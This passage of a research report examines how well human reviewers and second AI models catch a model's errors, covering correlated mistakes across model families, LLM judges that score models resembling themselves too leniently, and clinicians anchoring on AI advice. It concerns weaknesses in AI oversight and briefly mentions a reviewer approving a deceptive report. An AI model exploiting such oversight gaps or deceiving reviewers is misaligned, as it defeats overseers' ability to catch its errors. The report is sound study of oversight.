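Routing items between raters and the model removed most of the benefit of assistance but only part of the harm. Shi and colleagues combined assisted raters with a rule that took the answer of whichever was more confident, the rater or the model. The rule used the model's answer on 60% to 70% of items. Assistance therefore added little on many of the items where it had helped raters agree with a correct model, because the rule would have used the model's answer anyway. On items the model got wrong, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate when raters had candidate answers than when they were unassisted. With subtasks, the drop was 1.7 points, which could be chance. Raters with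 subtasks also reported more confidence, so the rule chose their answers more often.

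## Whether a second model would check as well as a person

In the two broader studies, people could have corrected the model on 9% to 13% of items. A second model might have offered as many corrections for less money. Shi and colleagues paid raters $15 for a session of about an hour and used three raters per item. If each judgement takes one minute, an item costs 75 cents, and a model's answer would usually cost a small fraction of that. So human review is worth paying for only if people catch errors that another model would miss.

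### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

Error consistency, κ, counts two models as matching whenever both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) object in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the models may have given different wrong answers, and that this difference would have warned a reviewer. κ also ignores how confident the models are. If one model gives an option a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, they can count as disagreeing although their probabilities are almost the same.

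Their own measure, $\kappa_p$, corrects both faults. Imagine drawing one answer from each model, using the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. The observed agreement is the chance that the two answers match, averaged over all $N$ questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o}p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x).$$

Now let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and suppose every question has $m$ options. Two independent models that spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options would agree on a share

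$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}.$$

As with κ, the measure is $(c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}})/(1-c_{\text{exp}})$.

Suppose two models are always certain and are each right on 70 of 100 four-option questions. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 20. κ is 0.52 whichever wrong answers they give, but $\kappa_p$ is 0.17 if their answers to those 20 questions never match and 0.58 if they always match.

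Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

Faulty answer keys could explain some of it. If 2% of the keys are wrong, two models that answer every question correctly will both be marked wrong on that 2%, with identical answers, and $\kappa_p$ will be 1. Such faults are common enough to matter. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes how new tests copy questions from older ones along with their errors.

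### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. The rough estimate given earlier for a student and a model was 39% on four-option questions, though from different exams.

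They also estimated what makes two models' wrong answers match. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. After allowing for these, if two models were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 5 points more often on that leaderboard and about 13 points more often on the smaller one.

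A second model may make the same errors as the first even if a different developer made it. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

A model is a lenient reviewer when it shares the mistakes of the model it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

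Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when models graded written answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

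### Why changing the model family does so little

The usual remedy is to have a model from one family check a model from another. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 open-weight models from five families. The models judged the same claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and the researchers counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim.

Most of their figures come from *probes* rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that the researchers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42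 to 0.35, but the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The two terms of the joint-error formula show why. The next table gives both terms for the first type of probe. It leaves out two families with only one model each, because those models were less accurate than average and appeared only in the cross-family pairs.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 |
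| Overlap expected by chance | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Excess due to correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Both accept a false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, so reducing it by a fifth lowers the rate of shared errors by about one percentage point. The other half is chance overlap, which depends only on the models' accuracy, and choosing a model from a different family does not improve accuracy. Individual pairs varied far more, sharing errors on 0.5% to 29% of false claims. Someone choosing a second model should therefore measure the pair's shared errors instead of relying on which families the models belong to.

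### Nine judges and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Gorbett and colleagues cite, reports that even a panel of nine model judges carries only about two votes' worth of independent information. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

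The average error correlation between two judges was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes whose average would be equally noisy:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18.$$

However many such judges one adds, the result can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The formula describes the noise in an average rather than the accuracy of a majority vote, but the accuracies support much the same conclusion. The judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 75% by majority vote. The nine judges together reached 72.0%, and the best one reached 71.8% alone.

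The answer key is a weakness because it depends on a poll, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Models that share a defensible minority reading are counted as making the same error. But the result was still 2.7 votes on the sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different test, where the judges chose the better of two replies and the key did not depend on a poll. So the figure of about two votes holds up for these nine models, which are no longer the newest.

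Kohli's comparison with people is weaker. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but the panels are simulated by drawing labels from the same pool of 100 answers used to set the key. If most people make the same mistake, it becomes the correct answer in the key, so the comparison misses the errors that people share most widely. The estimate also measures how much people's errors overlap with one another's, not with a model's.

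Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, explains why low correlations between pairs of models' errors don't guarantee that a panel will be reliable. A system that picks one of its members' answers must fail whenever all of them are wrong, and with three or more members, the pairwise correlations don't determine how often that happens. For example, three judges who are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, can all be wrong together on anything from 0% to 25% of cases. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in Chen's study missed the same 17, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all miss 2.3%.

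Using a different model is still better than asking the same one again. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared the two and found that repeated answers from one model shared the most errors.

| Error correlation | Same model asked again | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen, mixed questions | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |
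| Kohli, sentence pairs | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The rows come from different tasks and can't be compared with one another, but within each row the difference between model families is small.

### People compared with a second model

Shi and colleagues compared people and models on the same 3,163 test items. Sonnet's errors had a correlation (φ) of 0.60 with Gemini's, while people's errors had a correlation of about 0.41 with either model's. The accuracies and oracle accuracies that the paper reports are enough to calculate how much each checker could have helped Sonnet, which was right on 67.0% of these items.

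| Checker | Checker's accuracy | Only the checker right | Only Sonnet right | Both wrong | Sonnet errors on which the checker is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people (majority) | 64.6% | 12.1% | 14.5% | 20.9% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9% | 7.9% | 10.0% | 25.1% | 24% |

The people were slightly less accurate than Gemini but could have corrected 50% more of Sonnet's errors. They corrected more than Gemini did on seven of the eight tests.

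Gemini would also have made some of the people's corrections. But people were right on 12.1% of items where Sonnet was wrong, and Gemini was right on only 7.9%, so on at least 4.2% of items people were right and both models were wrong. No method of choosing between the two models' answers could have corrected those errors.

However, people's disagreements with Sonnet were only about as trustworthy as Gemini's. When either a person or Sonnet was right, but not both, the person was right 45% of the time. In the same comparison between Gemini and Sonnet, Gemini was right 44% of the time. People's advantage was that they disagreed with Sonnet more often.

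This comparison covers only one pair of models. Shi and colleagues also chose tests on which a screening model did badly. Other models may fail where that one did, which would make the two models look more alike than they are on ordinary work. The human answers are majority votes, and on the cultural questions one person working alone was right 60% of the time, compared with 71% for the majority.

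A second comparison supports the same conclusion but is less useful for review. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether 136 people and four models could tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with people's.

On pictures from the best image generator, the models detected 5.9% of the fakes on average and people detected 48.5%. Tan and colleagues describe the human result as no better than chance. A person tossing a coin would catch half the fakes but would also reject half the genuine photographs, whereas the models never rejected a genuine one. As with the rotated objects, guessing lowers the correlation, so a low correlation justifies adding a reviewer only if the reviewer also does better than chance on the cases the model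 gets wrong.

### A better or more different second model

A more accurate second model could match the people in the study by Shi and colleagues even if its errors overlapped with Sonnet's as much as Gemini's do. At that level of overlap (φ = 0.60), it would have to be right on about 74% of items, nine percentage points more than Gemini. If φ rose to 0.70, as the trend towards more similar mistakes suggests it might, the model would have to be right on about 78%.

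Improving accuracy also has a better record of reducing shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' written answers with probes, shared errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. Nearly all of the drop was in the overlap expected by chance, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the excess due to correlation barely changed.

But anyone who had a model with 74% accuracy would probably use it instead of Sonnet, and would then need a checker for that model's errors. A stronger model makes sense as a checker mainly when it is too slow or expensive to answer every case itself. Otherwise, it raises the standard that human review has to meet but leaves open whether people could still correct the stronger model's errors.

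A second model as accurate as Gemini could instead match the people if its errors were less correlated with the first model's, but φ would have to fall from 0.60 to about 0.42. In the studies above, switching to a different model family lowered the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.10, and Sonnet and Gemini already come from different companies. Goel and colleagues found that even Mamba, whose architecture differs from that of most language models, may not make errors different enough. None of these studies trained a model specifically to fail on different cases, so such a model might still match the people.

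On present evidence, people offer corrections that a comparable second model does not. Having people check 100 items at 75 cents each costs $75 and yields at least four corrections that neither Sonnet nor Gemini could supply, or at most about $19 per correction. This assumes someone can tell which of the people's disagreements to accept. The cost is trivial if a missed error would lead to an unsafe action, but it is hard to justify for most factual slips.

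It would fall if people checked only the cases where both models are likely to be wrong. A reviewer who sees only the models' disagreements will miss most of these cases. Gorbett and colleagues tested two automatic ways of finding them. One is to ask both models about a claim and its exact opposite. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. Depending on the dataset, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. It can't expose the rest, where both models accept the false claim and reject its opposite, and it needs an exact opposite for every claim.

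The other way is to rank the claims that both models accept by how close either probe came to rejecting them. Among the tenth of claims closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both accepted. A reviewer with limited time could start with that tenth. But Gorbett and colleagues did not test whether people would recognise those claims as false, and in the study by Xu and colleagues, people were also wrong on most of the answers a model was least sure of.

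## What reviewers do once they have seen the model's answer

At work, most reviewers see the model's answer before forming their own, so they can end up sharing the model's errors. In the first section's invented example, the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's (φ = 0), but φ rises to 0.58 once the reviewer has seen the model's answers. That is almost as high as the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors on the safety tasks (0.60), so a person who has seen the answer may be no more useful as an independent check than a second model.

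Reviewers who have seen the model's answer may *anchor* on it, which means that they start from it and adjust too little. They may accept it without much checking. Or they may count the same evidence twice, which is the correlation neglect described earlier.

Reviewers have most clearly lost their independence when they make a mistake they would not have made alone. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. The problem is not limited to AI, since in another experiment cited there, people did worse with inaccurate advice whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

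### Two large reviews of the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare different kinds of score, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in average performance divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores.

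| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – where the person alone was better | +0.46 |
| – where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| – on tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| – on tasks that involve creating content | +0.19 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. There was a loss on decision tasks, which is what review usually is, and a gain on creative tasks. The gain rests on only 34 results and could be chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

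One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. On hotel reviews that might be fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

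Both tasks had room for improvement. If the errors were independent, someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the model's would have reached 95% on the birds and 88% on the hotel reviews. But people who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question are mostly guessing, so they have no good way to tell when to keep their own answer over the model's.

These experiments are now old, and their results varied widely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, a newer review that covers only generative AI and pools 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone,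 the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step and had an agent from a different model family check more. They acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) examined more closely how people use a prediction. The researchers had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. They separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each abnormality and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results, which the AI did not have. Some radiologists judged the same patients both with and without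 the AI. The answer key was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combined gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled an abnormality out.

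To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for how a radiologist's odds change on seeing the AI's prediction:

$$\log(\text{odds after}) = b\,\log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d\,\log(\text{odds before}).$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and calculates this strength given everything they already know. In the best-fitting version, $b$ was 0.26, $d$ was 0.88, and radiologists judged the AI's prediction as if they had not seen the X-ray. So they gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its evidence and their own.

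Underweighting the AI's prediction can't explain the harm on its own. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reviewer who gives full weight to their own evidence and too little to the AI's, but allows for the overlap between the two, will never make a worse decision for having seen the prediction. Such a reviewer moves in the right direction but not far enough, while one who ignores the overlap can move in the wrong direction.

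In an invented example, 15% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who sees a shadow puts the chance at 60%. The AI detects the same shadow and usually gives such cases about 60% too, but it gives this one 30%. The radiologist should become less sure, because 30% is low for a case of this kind. But a radiologist who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence becomes more sure, because 30% is twice the average rate. With the fitted weights, and assuming the AI is calibrated, the radiologist's estimate rises from 60% to 64%.

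According to the fitted model, ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments. In those assessments, the AI's help increased the average gap between the radiologist's probability and the answer key (0 or 1) by 0.042, while ideal use would have reduced it by 0.085. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap still pointed radiologists in the right direction without exaggerating the evidence, and the gap shrank by 0.095. In the rest, radiologists were at risk of overshooting, and the gap grew by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes nearly cancel out.

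Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. For one common abnormality, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even if a miss costs far more, the AI should decide about half the cases alone, and most of the rest should go to a radiologist who has *not* seen its prediction. If radiologists used the predictions ideally, they should see them in most cases once misses are expensive.

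The AI in the experiment had only the image, so a newer model that can also use the clinical history might provide some of what the radiologists contributed. The answer key was a consensus of specialists, who could have made some of the same mistakes as the radiologists.

People can also give chatbots' answers too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) found substantial undertrust of AI in ChatBench, a dataset that includes people's answers with and without AI help.

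### When the advice is wrong

Other experiments have found people following an AI too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

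| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would be right on about 62% of the last forty mammograms and the very experienced ones on about 71%, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone. Even the very experienced radiologists gained little, because they corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions but introduced almost as many errors by departing from right ones.

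These radiologists may have deferred so much more than those in the study by Agarwal and colleagues partly because of the form of the advice. A radiologist can adjust partway toward a probability but has to accept or reject a single category. The run of ten correct suggestions probably also encouraged trust.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI gets worse. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They read in the instructions that the AI had been right 96% of the time in testing. In the experiment it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. As an extra clue, the last ten recordings came with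 pictures of different heart sounds.

Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, so participants avoided 58% of its errors there. Anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation. But after the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

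People with the AI's help never outperformed both the AI alone and unassisted people. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than unassisted people.

Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing each recommendation. These first answers did not become less accurate over the experiment, but participants became less confident in them. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

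A real fault would probably be subtler than an AI that is always wrong. The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the results. On the other hand, doctors at work have less time and more distractions.

### Overrides in a working hospital

Outside the laboratory, it is easy to count how often reviewers overrule an AI but much harder to find out how often they are right to. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans in a large American hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays a bright orange alert, so the radiologist knows its answer before looking at the scan.

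Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully.

Whether the first or second year's result is better depends on how many of the alerts were false. If 5% were false, radiologists in the first year wrongly rejected at least 25 of every 100 alerts. If 20% were false, radiologists in the second year wrongly accepted at least 8 of every 100.

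Repeat scans offer a little evidence about whether radiologists were right to override the AI. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, both found no clot in 54% of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Patients who return for a second scan are also unlikely to be typical, so these data can't be used to count correct and incorrect overrides.

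How often reviewers override a model doesn't show how carefully they review. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's alerts and others almost none. Those who rarely opened the alerts and those who opened them most often both agreed with 81% of the AI's positive results, while those in between agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the AI and the second was checking it closely.

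Reviewers may also have reasons unrelated to the evidence for approving an answer. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), a study of AI that checks the position of feeding tubes, clinicians worried that junior colleagues would not feel confident enough to overrule the AI. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), Bettelheim reports research which found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, a doctor who is fairly sure that the AI is wrong may still find it safer to agree.

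### How much reviewers differ

The radiologists' override rates varied partly because of habit. Reviewers also differ in skill, for example in face recognition, where software often proposes a match and a person then has to confirm it. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of nearly 4,000 people with the outputs of six face-recognition systems. People who scored higher on a standard test of face recognition were much more likely to agree with the algorithms about which faces were similar.

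In an interview with CU Boulder Today, Dobolyi said the systems perform about as well as high-scoring people and that an average person may be no better than a given model. An average reviewer who overrules such a system would therefore often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

A highly skilled reviewer would make fewer such mistakes but might also offer fewer corrections, because they see faces much as the software does. The study can't settle this because it measured agreement about how similar faces look, not overrides, and accurate judges often agree anyway. Agreement also sometimes depended on whether the faces were Black or white, and this pattern differed between systems, so a reviewer who suits one system may not suit another.

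### Answering first

The most obvious remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. This reduced overreliance in the earlier experiments mentioned in the first section, but it did not help in the heart-sound study. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect of answering first runs from about 27 points worse to 2 points better, so any benefit under those conditions is probably small.

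However, answering first also leaves a record of the reviewer's independent judgment. In the last three blocks, participants' first answers were more accurate than their final ones, so keeping the first answers would have avoided the harm. A hospital could store the doctor's first answer and the model's answer, then let a second doctor who has seen neither settle disagreements, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. This would combine independent answers instead of having the first doctor approve the model's, and it would take the same amount of time.

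In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested whether people made better use of an AI's answer, after giving their own, when they could see how confident the AI was. Online participants without medical training judged whether photographs of moles showed skin cancer. An accurate confidence score alone was not enough, but people adjusted their reliance better when they saw the same information as a frequency (how many similar cases out of a given number turn out to be cancer).

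### Evidence, explanations and feedback

Another approach is to give reviewers the model's evidence but not its verdict. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, this helped inexperienced raters without making them do worse on cases the model got wrong, though it did little for experienced raters. The clinical history in the radiology experiment had a similar effect, giving radiologists new information to consider but no conclusion.

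Explanations usually support the model's answer. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, they made no significant difference, and Cao and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI when it explained itself. But that review compared them with people working alone, so the gain could come from people more often following a model that was better than they were.

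Explanations may work better when people also find out whether the answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 had given participants such feedback. When people received explanations but no feedback, people and the model together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the tasks that came with feedback may have been easier to learn.

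Feedback doesn't always correct a false belief about an AI. In both experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. The labels were wrong, because all patients recovered at the same rate. Physicians saw the recoveries but still gave the treatment more often to the labelled patients and judged it more effective for them. The same happened when the treatment had no effect.

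In much AI oversight, feedback is also hard to get. A reviewer who wrongly approves a deceptive report may never find out.

### Choosing reviewers and dividing cases

If reviewers differ so much, an organisation could choose the good ones. Older work on faces offers some support for this. Biometric Update's *Researchers find combination of human experts and algorithms most accurate* describes a 2018 study in which trained face examiners paired with an algorithm were more accurate than two examiners together or the best algorithms alone. However, the researchers combined judgements that the examiner and the algorithm had made separately, so the examiners never had to resist a wrong answer from the algorithm.

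Reviewers who are good at the task are not always good at using advice. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did, but still followed many. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses of their own data, in which neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically benefited more. This fits the finding that a judge's confidence can matter more than their accuracy when two opinions are combined.

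Dividing the cases between people and AI means reviewers don't have to resist the model's advice. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol recommend this over having AI assist radiologists on every scan. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the benefit depends on knowing in advance what each does better.

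Where a person must still approve the model's answers, an organisation can test reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. The model's answer would be right in some of these cases and wrong in others, and the organisation could count how many right and wrong answers the reviewers overrule. Unlike a test of unassisted skill, this measures whether reviewers recognise the model's errors after seeing its answer, and whether they leave its correct answers alone.

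## Whether the gain lasts as models improve on atypical cases

The opportunity equals the model's error rate multiplied by the share of those cases that the person gets right. A better model has a lower error rate, but the share that people get right could rise or fall.

Three arguments lead to different forecasts of whether the gain will last. The first is that people help mainly on unusual cases, so they will add less as models learn to handle those cases. The second is that a good model's remaining errors will be strange ones, which people can spot more easily. The third is that developers train models on human labels and approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss.

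### Why rare cases have to be memorized

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman explained why a network needs to memorize rare examples to do well on cases like them. A network has memorized a training example if it gets that example right only because the example was in its training data.

Feldman assumes that data consist of a few common kinds of case and a great many rare ones. When a network meets a single odd example, it can't tell whether someone labelled it wrongly or whether it is the only specimen of a rare kind. If the label is wrong, memorizing it causes errors on just the few cases that resemble it. If the label is right, memorizing it helps with every later case of that kind. Rare kinds can make up a large share of all cases between them, so a network that ignores its one-off examples pays for it:

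$$\text{error} \ \ge\ \text{lowest possible error} + \tau m.$$

Here $m$ is the number of one-off training examples that the network gets wrong, and τ is the average frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once.

Suppose there are 2,000 rare kinds of case, each making up one case in 10,000, so together they account for a fifth of all cases. In a training set of 10,000 cases, about 736 of these kinds will appear once and about 736 will not appear at all. A network that treats the single examples as noise adds 736/10,000, or 7.4 percentage points, to its error rate. Memorizing them removes that error if one example is enough to recognize the next, but it doesn't help with the kinds that never appeared. With ten times as much training data, all 2,000 kinds would probably appear.

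Training a model on more data can be enough to remove a person's advantage on a rare kind of case. There may always be even rarer kinds, but people learn from limited experience too. If a disease affects one patient in 100,000, a doctor who sees 100,000 patients in a career will see it about once, while a model may have been trained on hundreds of published descriptions of it.

Older models did have trouble with unusual inputs. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, measured the atypicality of an input $x$ as

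$$a(x) = -\max_y \log \Pr(x\mid y),$$

which is high when $x$ would be improbable in every category $y$. For language models, they used the improbability of the text itself. A plain report that Delta Air Lines might file for bankruptcy was typical. A story about the tennis player Marat Safin that ran on into an item about a Houston man called "Mattress Mack" was not.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested image classifiers, a text classifier and Alpaca 7B, a small language model. Accuracy fell as inputs became less typical. At the same confidence level, the models were also wrong more often on atypical inputs. A rule that sends people only low-confidence cases would therefore miss some of the unusual cases where a person could help. The researchers improved the models' confidence scores by adjusting them for atypicality, which might allow a rule to find more of these cases. They also proved,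 for a simple classifier, that overconfidence on atypical inputs is worse when the training set is small, so more data should reduce this problem too.

### Hard diagnoses

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 compared doctors with a recent system, MAI-DxO, on both very hard and more ordinary cases. MAI-DxO has language models act as a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or the system starts with a short summary and has to ask for each further finding, which another model then supplies.

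According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors who could consult textbooks and online references were right on 36% of the hard cases, and those who could not were right on 22%. A second set contained more typical cases from an emergency department. The table's first two rows give the reported results (for the hard cases, with references), and the other rows are derived from them.

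| | Very hard cases | More typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO's accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors' accuracy | 36% | 47% |
| Highest possible opportunity | 17% | 20% |
| Opportunity if errors were independent | 6% | 9% |

The opportunity is probably smaller in the first column, because the hard cases were harder for the doctors but not for the system. If doctors helped mainly on unusual cases, it should be larger there. The 6% and 9% figures are also likely to be too high, because they assume that doctors and the system err independently. In the two broader oversight studies, people could make just under 60% of the corrections that would have been possible if their errors had been independent of the model's. With the same overlap in errors here, the figures would be about 4% and 6%.

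These doctors were generalists working alone, and in practice a specialist or a team would handle the hardest cases. The journal's cases are also published, so the models may have trained on some of them. But according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the improvement seems to have come from better models rather than the way Microsoft combined them. If so, the doctors' share of useful corrections could shrink further without anyone designing a new medical system.

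A model may sometimes identify the unusual explanation when doctors don't. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model, which had scanned the patient's records, flagged a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as the possible cause, and this was correct. This is a single case from a different study in *Science*, but it reverses the usual expectation that the human reviewer will catch what the machine misses.

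### Puzzles that are new to everyone

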